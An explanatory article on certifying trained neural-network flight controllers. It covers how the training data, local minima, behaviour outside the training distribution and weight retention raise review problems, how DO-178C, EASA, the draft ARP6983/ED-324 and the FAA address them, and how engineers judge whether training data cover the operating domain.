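# Certifying trained neural network flight controllers: training data, local minima, out-of-distribution behaviour and retention

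## Why a trained controller raises review problems of its own

A neural controller is a neural network whose output commands a vehicle's actuators or directly shapes their commands. Actuators are the devices that move an aircraft's control surfaces, set its engines or fire a spacecraft's thrusters. Rather than writing out the controller's behaviour as instructions, engineers choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers from examples, simulated flights or measurements taken in flight. Work on such controllers goes back to the early 1990s, and much of the early interest was in controlling damaged aircraft. An aeroplane with a failed aileron may still be flyable on its remaining surfaces and engines if the controller can quickly learn how to use them.

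Before a civil aircraft enters service, an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to accept evidence that the aircraft's software does what it should and nothing else. For ordinary flight software, that evidence links written requirements to lines of code and to tests. A neural controller's behaviour comes from its training, so part of the evidence has to come from the training too.

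### What the controller does in a closed loop

An autopilot can hold an aircraft's nose at a chosen pitch angle. If the pilot sets 5 degrees and the sensor reads 3, the error is 2 degrees. A very simple controller multiplies the error by a fixed number, its gain, and sends the result to the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the aircraft. With a gain of 0.5, the command is 1 degree. In this simplified example, each degree of elevator moves the nose by one degree before the next reading. The nose rises to 4 degrees, the error shrinks to 1 and the next command is 0.5. The following readings are 4.5, 4.75 and so on towards the target.

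This is a closed loop, because each command changes the controller's next input. If the gain in the same loop is raised to 2.5, the first command is 5 degrees, the nose overshoots to 8, and the errors run 2, −3, 4.5 and −6.75 degrees. Each command points in the right direction, but the aircraft swings further out each time. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, a 2005 NASA paper by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues on certifying controllers that learn, describes the same failure, in which a controller repeatedly over-corrects until its commands oscillate wildly. For conventional controllers, engineers have long had analytical methods for finding gains that avoid it. A neural network has no single gain to check, and a small average error in its commands does not prove that the loop is stable.

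### Three ways to obtain the weights

A network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures error or poor performance.

In training by imitation, a known controller serves as teacher. Take the smallest possible network, with one weight w and no curve, whose command is w times the pitch error. The teacher is the autopilot above, with its gain of 0.5. Training starts from a random weight, say 0.2. For an error of 2 degrees the teacher commands 1 degree and the network 0.4, so the squared difference, which is the loss, is 0.36. Gradient descent works out how the loss changes with the weight and takes a step downhill:

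slope = 2 × (0.4 − 1) × 2 = −2.4

new weight = 0.2 − 0.05 × (−2.4) = 0.32

The factor 0.05 is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The loss falls to about 0.13, and more steps move the weight towards 0.5. Real networks have hundreds of weights or many more, but training updates each one by the same rule or a refinement of it. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes imitating conventional controllers as an established use of networks in control.

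The loss forms a single valley when there is one weight, but it can form several when there are many weights and curved responses. The lowest point across all the valleys is the global minimum. A local minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change improves, though a better setting exists further away. Gradient descent ends up in whichever valley its starting point leads to. A number called the seed determines the random starting weights and the random order of the examples, so two runs on identical data with different seeds can produce different controllers.

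Reinforcement learning needs no teacher. The network issues commands in a simulator, and a formula scores the results. For the pitch autopilot, the score, or reward, might be minus the square of the remaining error. If the error is 2 degrees, a 1-degree command leaves an error of 1 degree and scores −1, while a 5-degree command overshoots by 3 degrees and scores −9. Training adjusts the weights to favour commands that bring more reward over time. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of training for an uncrewed wingman that joins formation with a piloted aircraft. The method uses one network to choose commands and another to estimate the expected reward, and it runs through thousands to millions of simulated interactions. A reviewer has no fixed file of examples to inspect, because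 the training data are the situations that came up in the simulator, and those depend partly on how the half-trained network was flying at the time.

The third way is adaptation in flight. The learning algorithms that Jacklin and colleagues describe almost all share one form:

new weights = old weights + learning gain × learning error

The learning error is typically the difference between what the aircraft did and what the current model predicted. Designers can use what the network learns to retune a conventional controller, or have the network add its own commands to that controller's. Either way, the learning must improve control within a few seconds to save a damaged aircraft. This pushes designers towards a high learning gain, but Emami and colleagues warn that aggressive learning can drive actuators to their limits and excite aircraft motions that the design model left out.

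For a reviewer, the most important division is between a pre-trained network, whose weights stay fixed in operation, and an online-learning network, whose weights keep changing during flight. Mackall, Nelson and Schumman use both terms in a 2002 NASA report, *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, and consider the pre-trained kind easier to verify because engineers can compute the expected output in advance and compare. Imitation and reinforcement learning usually take place before flight and yield pre-trained networks. Jacklin and colleagues point out that a program that learns in flight still behaves the same way every time it is given the same inputs and starting conditions. Verifying it is difficult because no two flights supply the same ones.

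### Why tracing and coverage lose their force

Two habits of software review depend on somebody having written the behaviour down. One is traceability. If a requirement reads "the autopilot shall never command more than 10 degrees of elevator", the reviewer can point to the line of code that applies the limit. The reviewer also traces each line back to a requirement, since a line without one may do something nobody asked for.

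A modest network for the pitch autopilot, with eight inputs, one layer of 20 neurons and one output, has 180 weights, leaving aside offset terms. No single weight represents the 10-degree limit. Mackall and colleagues note that changing one weight may alter the response over the entire input space. Individual requirements therefore can't be matched to individual weights. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Darren Cofer, an engineer at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, calls the traceability objectives irrelevant for trained models because neither weights nor individual lines of code represent design choices.

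Jacklin (2008) took a different view. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* went through 25 kinds of evidence expected under DO-178B, the airborne software standard of the time, and marked six as harder for adaptive systems. The design and traceability document was not among them. The two positions are probably closer than they look. A learning algorithm is ordinary code written to a specification, so its lines trace to requirements, but the numbers it produces do not. Reviewers can therefore have a complete traceability document for the program and still have no explanation of why the aircraft pitches as it does.

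Reviewers also routinely check structural coverage, using a tool that records which parts of the code run during the tests. An instruction such as "if airspeed is low, lower the nose, otherwise hold" has two branches, and if every test is flown at high airspeed, the "lower the nose" branch never runs. The reviewer sees this gap in the record and asks whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

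A network performs the same multiplications and additions for every input. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that every neuron does some work on every input, so a single test case can bring coverage to 100%. (Cofer co-wrote both works, so they are not independent sources, but anyone can check the point by reading the code of a small network.) Running the same test with random weights in place of the trained ones still gives 100% coverage, because the code has not changed. Coverage therefore cannot reveal unintended behaviour or too little training data, both of which Cofer lists among the things it misses.

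Code review is still useful. Mackall and colleagues report that NASA researchers split their network code into modules and tested it conventionally, path by path. Such tests find errors like a wrong index or an overflow. They add that this kind of verification covers the network software, not the training.

### The questions about training, and where they came from

What remains for the reviewer is a set of questions about the training itself:

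- Are the training data complete and correct?
- Did training stop at a poor local minimum?
- What does the controller do off its training distribution, that is, in conditions unlike those it met in training?
- Does the learned behaviour last?
- Which new review and test methods do the answers call for?

These points come from several sources rather than one official list. NASA researchers raised most of them between 2002 and 2008, and industry groups returned to several after 2020, wording them differently and grouping them with different issues.

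Mackall and colleagues had already raised some version of each problem in a long list of verification steps. They say training data should cover the entire domain to be learned, represent what the network will meet in use, and include every quantity that matters. For a landing, speed, altitude and angle of attack are not enough, because flap setting and landing gear position also affect the aircraft. They ask engineers to watch the learning curve for signs that training is stuck at a local minimum, and warn that a low mean squared error does not show adequate training over the whole flight envelope. For retention, they include a limited but practical check that nothing alters the weights when engineers load them into a new system. Johann Schumann writes in an appendix that no standard methods existed, even for pre-trained networks.

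Three years later, Jacklin and colleagues examined the different problems raised by learning in flight. They asked whether the learning would converge, and to the same answer each time, whether it would converge fast enough, and whether it would stay stable. They treated local minima as part of the convergence problem. A crew may have to restart the system in the air, from whatever conditions hold at that moment, and the restarted learning may settle on a different solution, a problem that pre-trained networks avoid. The paper also describes how good performance can spoil learning. When the aircraft flies well, the commands hardly vary, so the algorithm begins to fit its model to sensor noise and, if nothing is done, the model tends towards zero.

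Reviewers first have to decide whether the aircraft needs a learning controller at all. If engineers can list the flight conditions in advance, they can use gain scheduling, which stores a set of gains for each condition and switches between them. This fails for damage, because nobody can list every way a wing might break.

According to Jacklin, the FAA had certified no adaptive flight control system for use in national airspace by 2008. The six items he considered hard included the performance requirements, the verification plan and the test cases. Some developers disagreed and argued that existing methods could satisfy every guideline in the standard. Jacklin granted that one can always write the documents, but objected that the standard gave no measure of whether their contents were adequate. The FAA and a designated engineering representative, an engineer whom the FAA appoints to make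 findings on its behalf, had to judge this without a certified precedent for comparison. This is the best early argument for new methods rather than more paperwork. Jacklin also admitted that, without a precedent, nobody could tell how complete his list of gaps was.

The later lists shift from networks that learn in flight to networks trained beforehand. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise a 2021 statement of concerns from the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE. These concerns include whether training data are sufficient (complete, correct and representative) and how to minimise unintended behaviour. They also include two issues missing from the questions above, namely whether people can interpret what the network does and how its statistical guarantees fit with the conventional systems around it. The summary does not list local minima separately, but covers performance on new data instead.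 This is a reasonable substitute up to a point, since a network stuck in a poor local minimum will often test badly, but tests can reveal poor performance only in the conditions they cover.

The third question needs careful wording because a controller's operating domain, the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work, need not match its training distribution. Under the FAA's engineering characteristics for trained models, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report them, outputs for inputs outside the operating domain count as unintended. Cofer takes a broader view and distinguishes three cases: new inputs inside the domain but between the training points, small disturbances around the training points, and inputs near the edge of the domain. The first case is the awkward one for a reviewer because the aircraft is allowed to fly in those conditions and the requirements apply in full,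 but no training example covers that input.

Hobbs and colleagues address a similar subject but do not offer a list of this kind. They start from five accidents, such as injury or loss of the aircraft, derive six hazards from them, and then ask how each signal in the system could contribute. They attribute unsafe commands from the network to training that did not consider safety constraints, and their remedy is to penalise violations or run an independent safety monitor during training. Their analysis shows how a training fault could affect two aircraft in formation, but not how a reviewer could find that fault in the training record.

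### One gap, several questions

The questions overlap, and a slightly larger version of the toy autopilot shows how. Let flap setting be a second input f, with 0 for flaps up and 1 for flaps down. The network's command is now

command = (w + v × f) × pitch error

where v is a second weight. Suppose the teacher's gain is 0.5 with flaps up and 0.3 with flaps down. The operating domain includes landing, but every training example comes from cruise, with flaps up.

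In all those examples f is zero, so v has no effect on the loss and gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. Training brings w to 0.5 and the loss to zero, which is the global minimum. One seed might start v at 0.1, which makes the gain with flaps down 0.6, twice what the teacher would use but stable in this simple loop. Another might start v at −0.7, which makes the gain −0.2, so the controller pushes the nose the wrong way. On the approach to the runway, an error of 2 degrees would then grow to 2.4, then 2.9, then 3.5.

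So in the data gap, the controller is outside its training distribution but still within its operating domain. Proof that training reached the global minimum would not have helped, since both networks reached it, and structural coverage would not have helped either, since it was already 100% after the first test in cruise.

Learning in flight can repair one gap but damage behaviour that the reviewer has already accepted. Suppose the second network keeps learning during the approach and receives perfect corrections. With flaps down, the two weights have equal influence on the command, so gradient descent moves them equally until their sum is 0.3. That takes w from 0.5 to 0.75 and v from −0.7 to −0.45. The landing is now right, but the gain in cruise, which was correct before, is 50% too high.

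Limits on the inputs catch some of these cases. The sample specification in Mackall and colleagues, for a network that supplied aerodynamic data to the controller of a research F-15, covers altitudes from 5,000 to 50,000 feet and speeds from Mach 0.2 to 1.6. The software replaces any value outside those ranges with the nearest limit, so an aircraft at 3,000 feet gets the answer for 5,000. It also handles one combination of inputs, capping the angle of attack at 20 degrees in slower or higher flight and at 14 degrees otherwise. But flap setting and gear position are not among the network's eight inputs, so the software cannot limit them. Instead, a note in the specification excludes the landing configuration from the envelope. That is sound for a research aircraft, as long as somebody makes sure that the network is off when the flaps come down.

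## Which rules apply and what evidence they ask for

The specification for the research F-15 excluded landing. For a civil aircraft, someone has to decide whether such an exclusion is acceptable and what evidence must support the rest of the flight envelope. A review therefore begins with the basis of approval, which is the set of rules and agreements the authority will use to judge the design.

As of October 2026, the basis for certification combines a software standard from 2011, European guidance that is being turned into rules, an unfinished international standard and case-by-case agreements in the United States. The newer documents mainly cover networks that stop learning before flight, and two of them exclude the safety levels that flight control usually needs.

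### DO-178C and the design assurance level

DO-178C is the usual basis for approving airborne software. RTCA, a US standards association, published it in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues the same text as ED-12C. DO-178C replaced DO-178B, the edition that Jacklin examined.

The amount of evidence depends on the design assurance level. Before software work begins, engineers assess what could happen if each function failed or malfunctioned. Level A applies if the result could be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major, D if minor, and E if there would be no effect on safety. A controller with full authority over an airliner's control surfaces would normally be level A, since a wrong command can destroy the aircraft. A display that suggests a fuel-saving altitude can be level D, because the pilot can ignore it.

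DO-178C lists 26 objectives for level D, 62 for C, 69 for B and 71 for A. At level D, applicants mostly have to show by testing that the software meets its high-level requirements. From level C upwards, they must also write low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, trace the code to those requirements, check it against them and measure structural coverage. Nobody writes low-level requirements for a network's weights, and a single test can bring the network's structural coverage to 100%.

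If a network cannot meet an objective, the applicant may propose other evidence. According to Jacklin, FAA policy in 2008 allowed developers to follow DO-178B or use an alternative means of compliance. But nobody had defined the alternatives, so most developers treated the standard as compulsory. The FAA now settles novel cases through issue papers, in which it and the applicant record the problem and agree on a method of showing compliance. They need to agree early, because the FAA may not accept unusual evidence collected before the agreement.

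The six DO-178B items that Jacklin marked as harder for adaptive systems show where learning in flight strained the older edition:

- the performance requirements
- the software requirements and those derived from them
- the verification plan
- the test cases and procedures
- the plan for software aspects of certification, in which the applicant explains at the outset how it will comply
- the life-cycle data, meaning the records that development leaves behind

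He considered the certification plan and the life-cycle data hard partly because the requirements and tests were hard. The underlying problem was the requirements. Engineers specify conventional controllers using measures such as gain margin, the factor by which the gain could rise before the loop becomes unstable. In the simple pitch autopilot, the error changes by a factor of 1 minus the gain at each reading, so it dies away as long as the gain is between 0 and 2. A gain of 0.5 has a margin of 4, and a requirement for a margin of at least 2 is easy to test. If the controller learns in flight and raises its gain to 1.6, the margin drops to 1.25. A ground test establishes the margin only for the weights the computer holds at the time.

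Simulation was the main remedy. Jacklin describes a sequence of tests that starts with desktop models, moves to the actual flight computer and then to a piloted motion simulator, and ends with the aircraft. DO-178B allowed credit towards certification for both high-fidelity simulation and flight tests. However, simulation helps only with failures that the team has thought to simulate.

### A runway-sign reader at level D

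In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel tried to satisfy the existing DO-178C standard. Their hypothetical network finds airport signs in pictures from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. The network itself does not control anything. The study places it in three products, and the required assurance level is higher where a mistake would have worse consequences.

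One product reads each sign aloud to a pilot who can still see it, which justifies level D. Another detects signs such as "do not enter" and brakes the aircraft if the crew ignores a warning. The team rates it level C because the pilot can override the brake. On an aircraft that taxis itself, the network's output would go straight to the control system, and the level would be B or A.

DO-178C does not mention training data. The team treated the training set as part of the network's requirements, because the examples define what the network should do. Engineers reviewed the examples for accuracy, consistency and agreement with the written requirements, much as they would review a specification. The written requirements were ordinary and testable. The network had to recognise signs between 10 and 30 pixels high, process an image within 100 milliseconds and detect signs with an average precision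 above 95%.

Dmitriev and colleagues used a flight simulator to generate about 1,000 images at four US airports. They selected 500, shuffled them and used 275 for training, 75 for tuning and 150 for testing. About 50 frames from public cockpit videos provided a more realistic test. Average precision on the tuning images exceeded 99%, and they conclude that the level D version can meet its objectives.

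This is good evidence that the paperwork for level D is feasible, but weaker evidence that the network works. Because the team shuffled the images before dividing them, the test images show the same four airports as the training images, and a good score on them is little evidence that the network would work at a fifth. The team also used the real frames for further training later, so they can no longer serve as an independent test. The team ran the tests on an ordinary PC, without the camera or the embedded hardware.

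The objectives that DO-178C adds at level C prevent certification of the braking and self-taxiing versions. They require a human-readable design between the requirements and the code, which a trained network does not have. Coverage measurement also becomes stricter at each level, from statements at C to decisions at B and combinations of conditions at A, but none of these measures shows which signs the network has learned to recognize. More test images would not meet these objectives, which concern the design and the code rather than performance. Performance would also need to improve. The team chose its numbers arbitrarily, but a precision of 95% allows roughly one error in 20 signs. A pilot might accept that error rate from a voice prompt, but nobody would accept it from a system that steers the aircraft.

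### European guidance on its way to becoming rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wrote general guidance first and is now turning it into regulation. It describes this process in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). EASA published its current AI roadmap in May 2023 and Issue 02 of its concept paper, a 283-page guide for systems that assist people or work alongside them, in March 2024. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment containing detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. EASA says these specifications respond to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

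Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Unmanned Airspace had earlier reported that the second proposal was due in 2026. Until the rules are final, EASA handles applications through special conditions and certification review items, which set the requirements project by project.

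The guidance centres on learning assurance, meaning planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants must define quality requirements for their data, including completeness and correct labels, and verify the data against them. They must keep the training, validation and test sets suited to the operating domain, measure performance on independent data and document the path from raw data to each version of the model. If they convert the trained model for the aircraft's computer, they must show that the conversion has not degraded its behaviour.

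EASA also asks for generalisation bounds, which are upper limits, stated with a probability, on how much worse the network may perform on new inputs than in its tests. Most such bounds assume that the new inputs resemble the test inputs in kind and frequency, which may well not hold for a damaged aircraft. EASA funded a research project, MLEAP, to look for practical methods of assessing generalisation, data completeness and robustness, so applicants don't yet have ready-made methods to use.

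Under the guidance, applicants need to qualify the training environment only if they want credit for it, and EASA prefers them to rely on it as little as possible. Most of the scrutiny therefore falls on the frozen model that flies. This approach suits a pre-trained network but does not cover one that changes in service. EASA said it would initially accept only systems trained offline on labelled examples, and only where no learned component is level A or B.

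EASA has proposed extending those limits. Its draft Issue 03 of the concept paper, released on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and "Level 3" applications, meaning advanced automation in which the human may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). These AI levels describe how work is divided between people and machines, and are separate from the design assurance levels. A neural controller that moves the control surfaces while a pilot supervises would seem to be Level 2, and one on an aircraft without real-time human supervision would be Level 3. The comment period ended on 12 August, and the draft is not binding.

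### The international standard, ARP6983/ED-324

Aviation authorities on both sides of the Atlantic would prefer one accepted method, as they have for conventional software. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, a standards body for the aerospace and automotive industries, has been working on a standard since 2019. It will be numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324.

Publication of the standard has been delayed. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to an FAA meeting in August 2025, gave a target of June 2026. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and planned another ballot for March 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the European half of the committee, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Reviewers can draw questions from the draft, but applicants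 can't yet claim compliance with it.

The draft adds a separate development process for the trained part of a system, between the system's requirements and the ordinary software and hardware standards. In the stages listed by Bezzecchi and colleagues, the applicant writes requirements for the trained component, sets criteria for the data, plans how to collect and prepare them, and divides them into training, validation and test sets. The applicant then trains the model and verifies the data and the model against their requirements. Finally, the applicant must show that the model keeps the performance it achieved in training when it runs on the aircraft's hardware. This last check is done at the level of the surrounding system, because the ordinary software standards don't include a trained model to compare the finished code with.

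The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning that finishes before deployment, and only up to level C. If the hazard assessment gives a higher level, the applicant cannot use the standard. SAE International and EUROCAE present these limits as a precaution because the technology is new, and have left reinforcement learning for a second issue. EUROCAE plans a report on the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning by June 2027, so guidance in the standard itself will probably come later.

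The FAA took part in the committee's work but has a more basic complaint. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it worries that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model they deploy. The flaps example from the pitch autopilot supports both views. A careful process would have caught the missing landing data before training began, but records of that process can't show how the finished network behaves at flap settings between up and down, so somebody has to examine the network itself.

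### The FAA's roadmap and its list of model characteristics

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* contains principles rather than detailed certification rules. Under these principles, applicants should use existing safety processes wherever these work, begin with low-criticality functions and extend the methods as experience grows. The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation. The first approvals are to cover only learned AI.

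In meetings with industry, the FAA has been more specific about evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the trained model and then show that the deployed system meets them:

- precision: how closely the output agrees with the expected output in the modelling data
- behaviour: what the model does inside and outside its operating domain
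- expected error: a statistical measure of the error on new inputs
- level of confidence: a statistical assessment of how good the output is
- sensitivity: how much the output changes when an input changes slightly
- data completeness: whether the modelling data cover the valid range of inputs

Most of these can look fine while one fails. The two autopilot networks trained only in cruise had perfect precision because they reproduced their training examples without error. Their measured error would also be zero if the engineers tested them only with the flaps up. Their sensitivity to pitch error would look normal. Only data completeness fails, because the data contain no examples with the flaps down, which is a valid input.

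The list has no entry for how training ended. Like the 2021 statement of concerns, it relies on performance tests to expose a poor local minimum, so one may go undetected if its effects appear only in conditions the tests don't cover.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report on work done between 2021 and 2024, lists autonomous flight control among the promising applications. It also says that how to certify these applications with confidence is still uncertain.

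### Which neural controllers fit these rules

Imitation learning fits the rules best because its examples come with known correct answers. This makes it supervised learning, which both the European guidance and the draft standard cover when the training is done offline. Only the proposed Issue 03 covers reinforcement learning. A developer might get around this by training one network through reinforcement and a second to imitate it, because the second network's training would be supervised. The examples would then be only as good as the first network, and the reviewer would have to ask where that network's behaviour came from. None of these documents provides a way to certify a network that learns in flight.

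Even the imitating network needs a design assurance level above C if it has full authority over the control surfaces, and neither EASA's initial policy nor the draft standard goes above C. Run-time assurance may avoid this problem by limiting what the network can do and letting an independent conventional system override it. If the safety assessment shows that the rest of the system contains the network's errors, the network may qualify for a lower level. However, Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that EASA gives no reduction merely because the learned component is part of a larger system, and that applicants must apply the full rigour of whatever level the component receives.

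### Spacecraft, where the mission's owner accepts the risk

A type certificate is an authority's finding that an aircraft design is airworthy. No authority issues one for a spacecraft. The United States requires an FAA licence for commercial launches and re-entries, but the licence is meant to protect the public on the ground and in the air, and does not certify that the spacecraft will work.

The decision to accept remaining risk therefore falls largely to whoever runs the mission. At NASA, programme and project managers formally accept the risk, and engineering and safety authorities outside the project's chain of command review their decision. NASA's general software rules apply to a neural controller as they do to other flight software. In Europe, the standards of the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) bind a supplier when the customer writes them into the contract.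 The 2024 ECSS machine-learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, gives guidelines for developing, verifying and validating learned functions but sets no requirements, so a customer who wants particular evidence about training has to ask for it in the contract.

NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) also list evidence for trained networks in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*. They wrote the list for aircraft, partly to help the FAA develop guidance, but much of it concerns the network itself and applies equally well to a spacecraft. They ask for representative, relevant, complete and accurate data, reasons for the choice of algorithm, and evidence that the model copes with unseen, disturbed and unexpected inputs.

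They also want performance results from three stages: during development, after development, and after engineers have converted the model into executable software. Comparing the results helps locate a fault. If a thruster controller meets its accuracy target in the laboratory but misses it on the flight processor, the conversion is a more likely cause than the training data.

Agogino and colleagues restrict the list to static networks trained offline on labelled examples, which excludes reinforcement learning and learning in flight. They don't say how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk. An aircraft applicant can negotiate that amount with a regulator that judges many designs, but a spacecraft project has to set it itself, usually under pressure from a launch date and a budget.

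### How far approval has gone

The clearest precedent is a Collins Aerospace tool that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of a slower conventional calculation. The company chose this function as a low-risk trial at level D. It gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the network, its operating domain, and its training data and procedure. The company and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper that applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards.

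Bezzecchi and colleagues see this as proof that existing processes can certify new learning algorithms. Cofer, one of the three, works for Collins, and the claim is somewhat generous. The agreement establishes what evidence the FAA will accept for an advisory function that a pilot can disregard. It establishes little about a network inside a control loop, where a bad output moves the aircraft before anyone can judge it.

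EASA expected its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports a later forecast by Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, that an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026. EASA's September 2026 paper names no approved product, so it is unclear whether that happened. Either way, a traffic detector would be another aid to perception.

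Jacklin reported in 2008 that no controller that learns in flight had been approved, and this is very probably still true. The accounts that regulators and standards bodies gave between 2024 and 2026 mention no such approval, and their policy of starting with fixed models makes one unlikely.

### The evidence requested for each training question

For each question about training, the table lists the evidence each rule set calls for. The ARP6983/ED-324 entries describe a draft, and the FAA entries combine the agency's roadmap with the characteristics it has presented to industry.

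| Question about training | DO-178C | EASA guidance | Draft ARP6983/ED-324 | FAA | Agogino and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the data complete and correct? | Nothing specific to training data | Data quality requirements and verification against them | Quality criteria; collection and preparation methods; separate data sets | Modelling data across the valid range of inputs | Representative, relevant, complete and accurate data |
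| Did training stop at a poor local minimum? | Nothing specific | Performance on independent data; records of training runs | Verification of the trained model against its requirements | Precision and expected error | Performance during and after development; reasons for the choice of algorithm |
| What happens off the training distribution? | Robustness tests with abnormal inputs | Generalisation bounds; tests with disturbances and adverse conditions | Performance thresholds; limits on unintended behaviour | Expected error, confidence and sensitivity; behaviour outside the domain | Generalisation and robustness to unseen or unexpected inputs |
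| Does the behaviour last? | Configuration control; fresh verification after changes | Frozen model; analysis of platform changes; monitoring for drift in service | No learning in operation; same performance after implementation | Fixed models in the first approvals | Performance of the executable version; static model in service |
| Which new methods are acceptable? | Alternative methods by agreement with the authority | Formal methods, run-time monitors and automated test generation, all under study | A separate development process for the trained component | Case-by-case issue papers | Formal methods; coverage of requirements by the data |

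## Judging whether the training data are complete

The European guidance, the draft international standard and the FAA all call for complete training data but don't specify how applicants should show it. Completeness depends on what the data should cover, so a reviewer examines the operating domain before the data files.

Engineers first state the domain, then list its variables and how they depend on each other, and then measure how much of the domain the data cover. Next they account for the gaps, check that the examples and their labels are accurate, and keep the test data separate from everything used in training. In the toy autopilot, they would discover the missing landing data at the second step, when they listed flap setting as a variable and looked for it in the files.

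### Stating the operating domain and its variables

Guidance documents usually call the operating domain the operational design domain. Agogino and colleagues define it in terms of the environment a system is designed for, including all foreseeable operating conditions. Those conditions include failures such as a jammed elevator. If a controller has to cope with a jam, its domain must include the jam and the range of positions in which the elevator might stick. Otherwise, nobody can count the jam examples missing from the training data.

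The list needs to include every quantity that changes the correct command, even those the network doesn't receive. Suppose the toy autopilot had no input for flap setting and was trained on equal numbers of cruise and landing examples. For a pitch error of 2 degrees, the teacher commands 1 degree with flaps up and 0.6 degrees with flaps down. The network can output only one command for that error, and training on squared error brings it to the average, 0.8 degrees, which is wrong in both cases however much data is added.

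Choosing the variables requires knowledge of the aircraft. The network on the research F-15 reproduced 26 aerodynamic coefficients, which describe how the air's forces on the aircraft change with its motion and controls. Mackall and colleagues report that each coefficient depended on three to five variables, drawn from Mach number, altitude, angle of attack, sideslip (the angle at which the air meets the nose from one side) and the positions of the control surfaces.

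Judging whether the data are complete requires knowing how the variables constrain one another, as well as their ranges. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) divides the description of a domain into a taxonomy, which lists the variables and their ranges, and an ontology, which records how they interact. The F-15 specification allowed altitudes up to 50,000 feet and speeds down to Mach 0.2. At 50,000 feet the air is too thin for the aircraft to hold level flight at Mach 0.2, so data for level flight don't need to include that combination to be complete.

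Excluding flight conditions from the training data as unrealistic needs care if the controller is supposed to handle damage. Pilots may never fly at high speed with a large sideslip angle, so engineers might leave that combination out. But an aircraft that has just lost part of its fin could reach it within seconds.

The training data should also extend somewhat beyond the domain. A state at the edge of the flight envelope then has training examples on both sides, and the network doesn't have to extrapolate as soon as the aircraft leaves the envelope. Mackall and colleagues show a training and testing envelope for the F-15's network that was larger than its operating envelope.

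### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Experts normally write down the dependencies, which is difficult when they involve something like weather. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center try to recover the domain from recorded data instead.

Their method treats each recorded state as an anchor and places a bump around it. The bump's height is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. If the bump has the same width in every direction, its height at a state x is

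height = exp(−½ × (distance from x to the anchor ÷ width)²)

The method then combines all the bumps into a single score, the affinity:

affinity = 1 − (1 − height 1) × (1 − height 2) × … × (1 − height N)

A state one width away from each of two anchors gets 0.61 from each and has an affinity of about 0.85. The state counts as inside the domain if its affinity exceeds a threshold.

The spacing of the data determines the width of each bump. An anchor in a crowded region gets a bump up to √(ln N) times as wide as the median distance between nearest neighbours, which is about 2.6 times for 1,000 anchors. An isolated anchor gets a much narrower bump, so a stray record adds little to the domain. To set the threshold, engineers hold back some records and decide what share of future valid states they are willing to exclude, perhaps 10%. If they also have records from outside the domain, the method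 narrows the nearest bumps until the affinity at those points falls below a chosen limit.

The team tested the method on prototypes of the vertical and horizontal parts of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system, with 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states respectively. Earlier research had already defined both domains, so the team could check the results on a million test points for each part. At every threshold, more than 99% of the points that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. But at thresholds up to the one for a 10% exclusion budget, it identified only 59% to 63% of the test points inside the vertical domain and 46% to 66% of those inside the horizontal one.

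Christensen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the records, which do not cover large parts of the known domains. This is the most useful result for a reviewer judging completeness, because it means the method can measure what the data lack. The percentages probably understate the problem, because the team generated half the test points by shifting recorded states slightly, so the test favoured regions with data.

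The method also has to exclude gaps within the data. The convex hull, a simpler approach, is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data, so it fills these gaps. In one test, the team removed the records of encounters with a vertical separation of at most 300 feet and at most 8 seconds to the closest approach. The convex hull wrongly included 54.7% of test points from that region, while the kernel method (the bumps are called kernels) included 4.2%. After the team supplied the removed records as examples of what to exclude, this fell to 0.55%.

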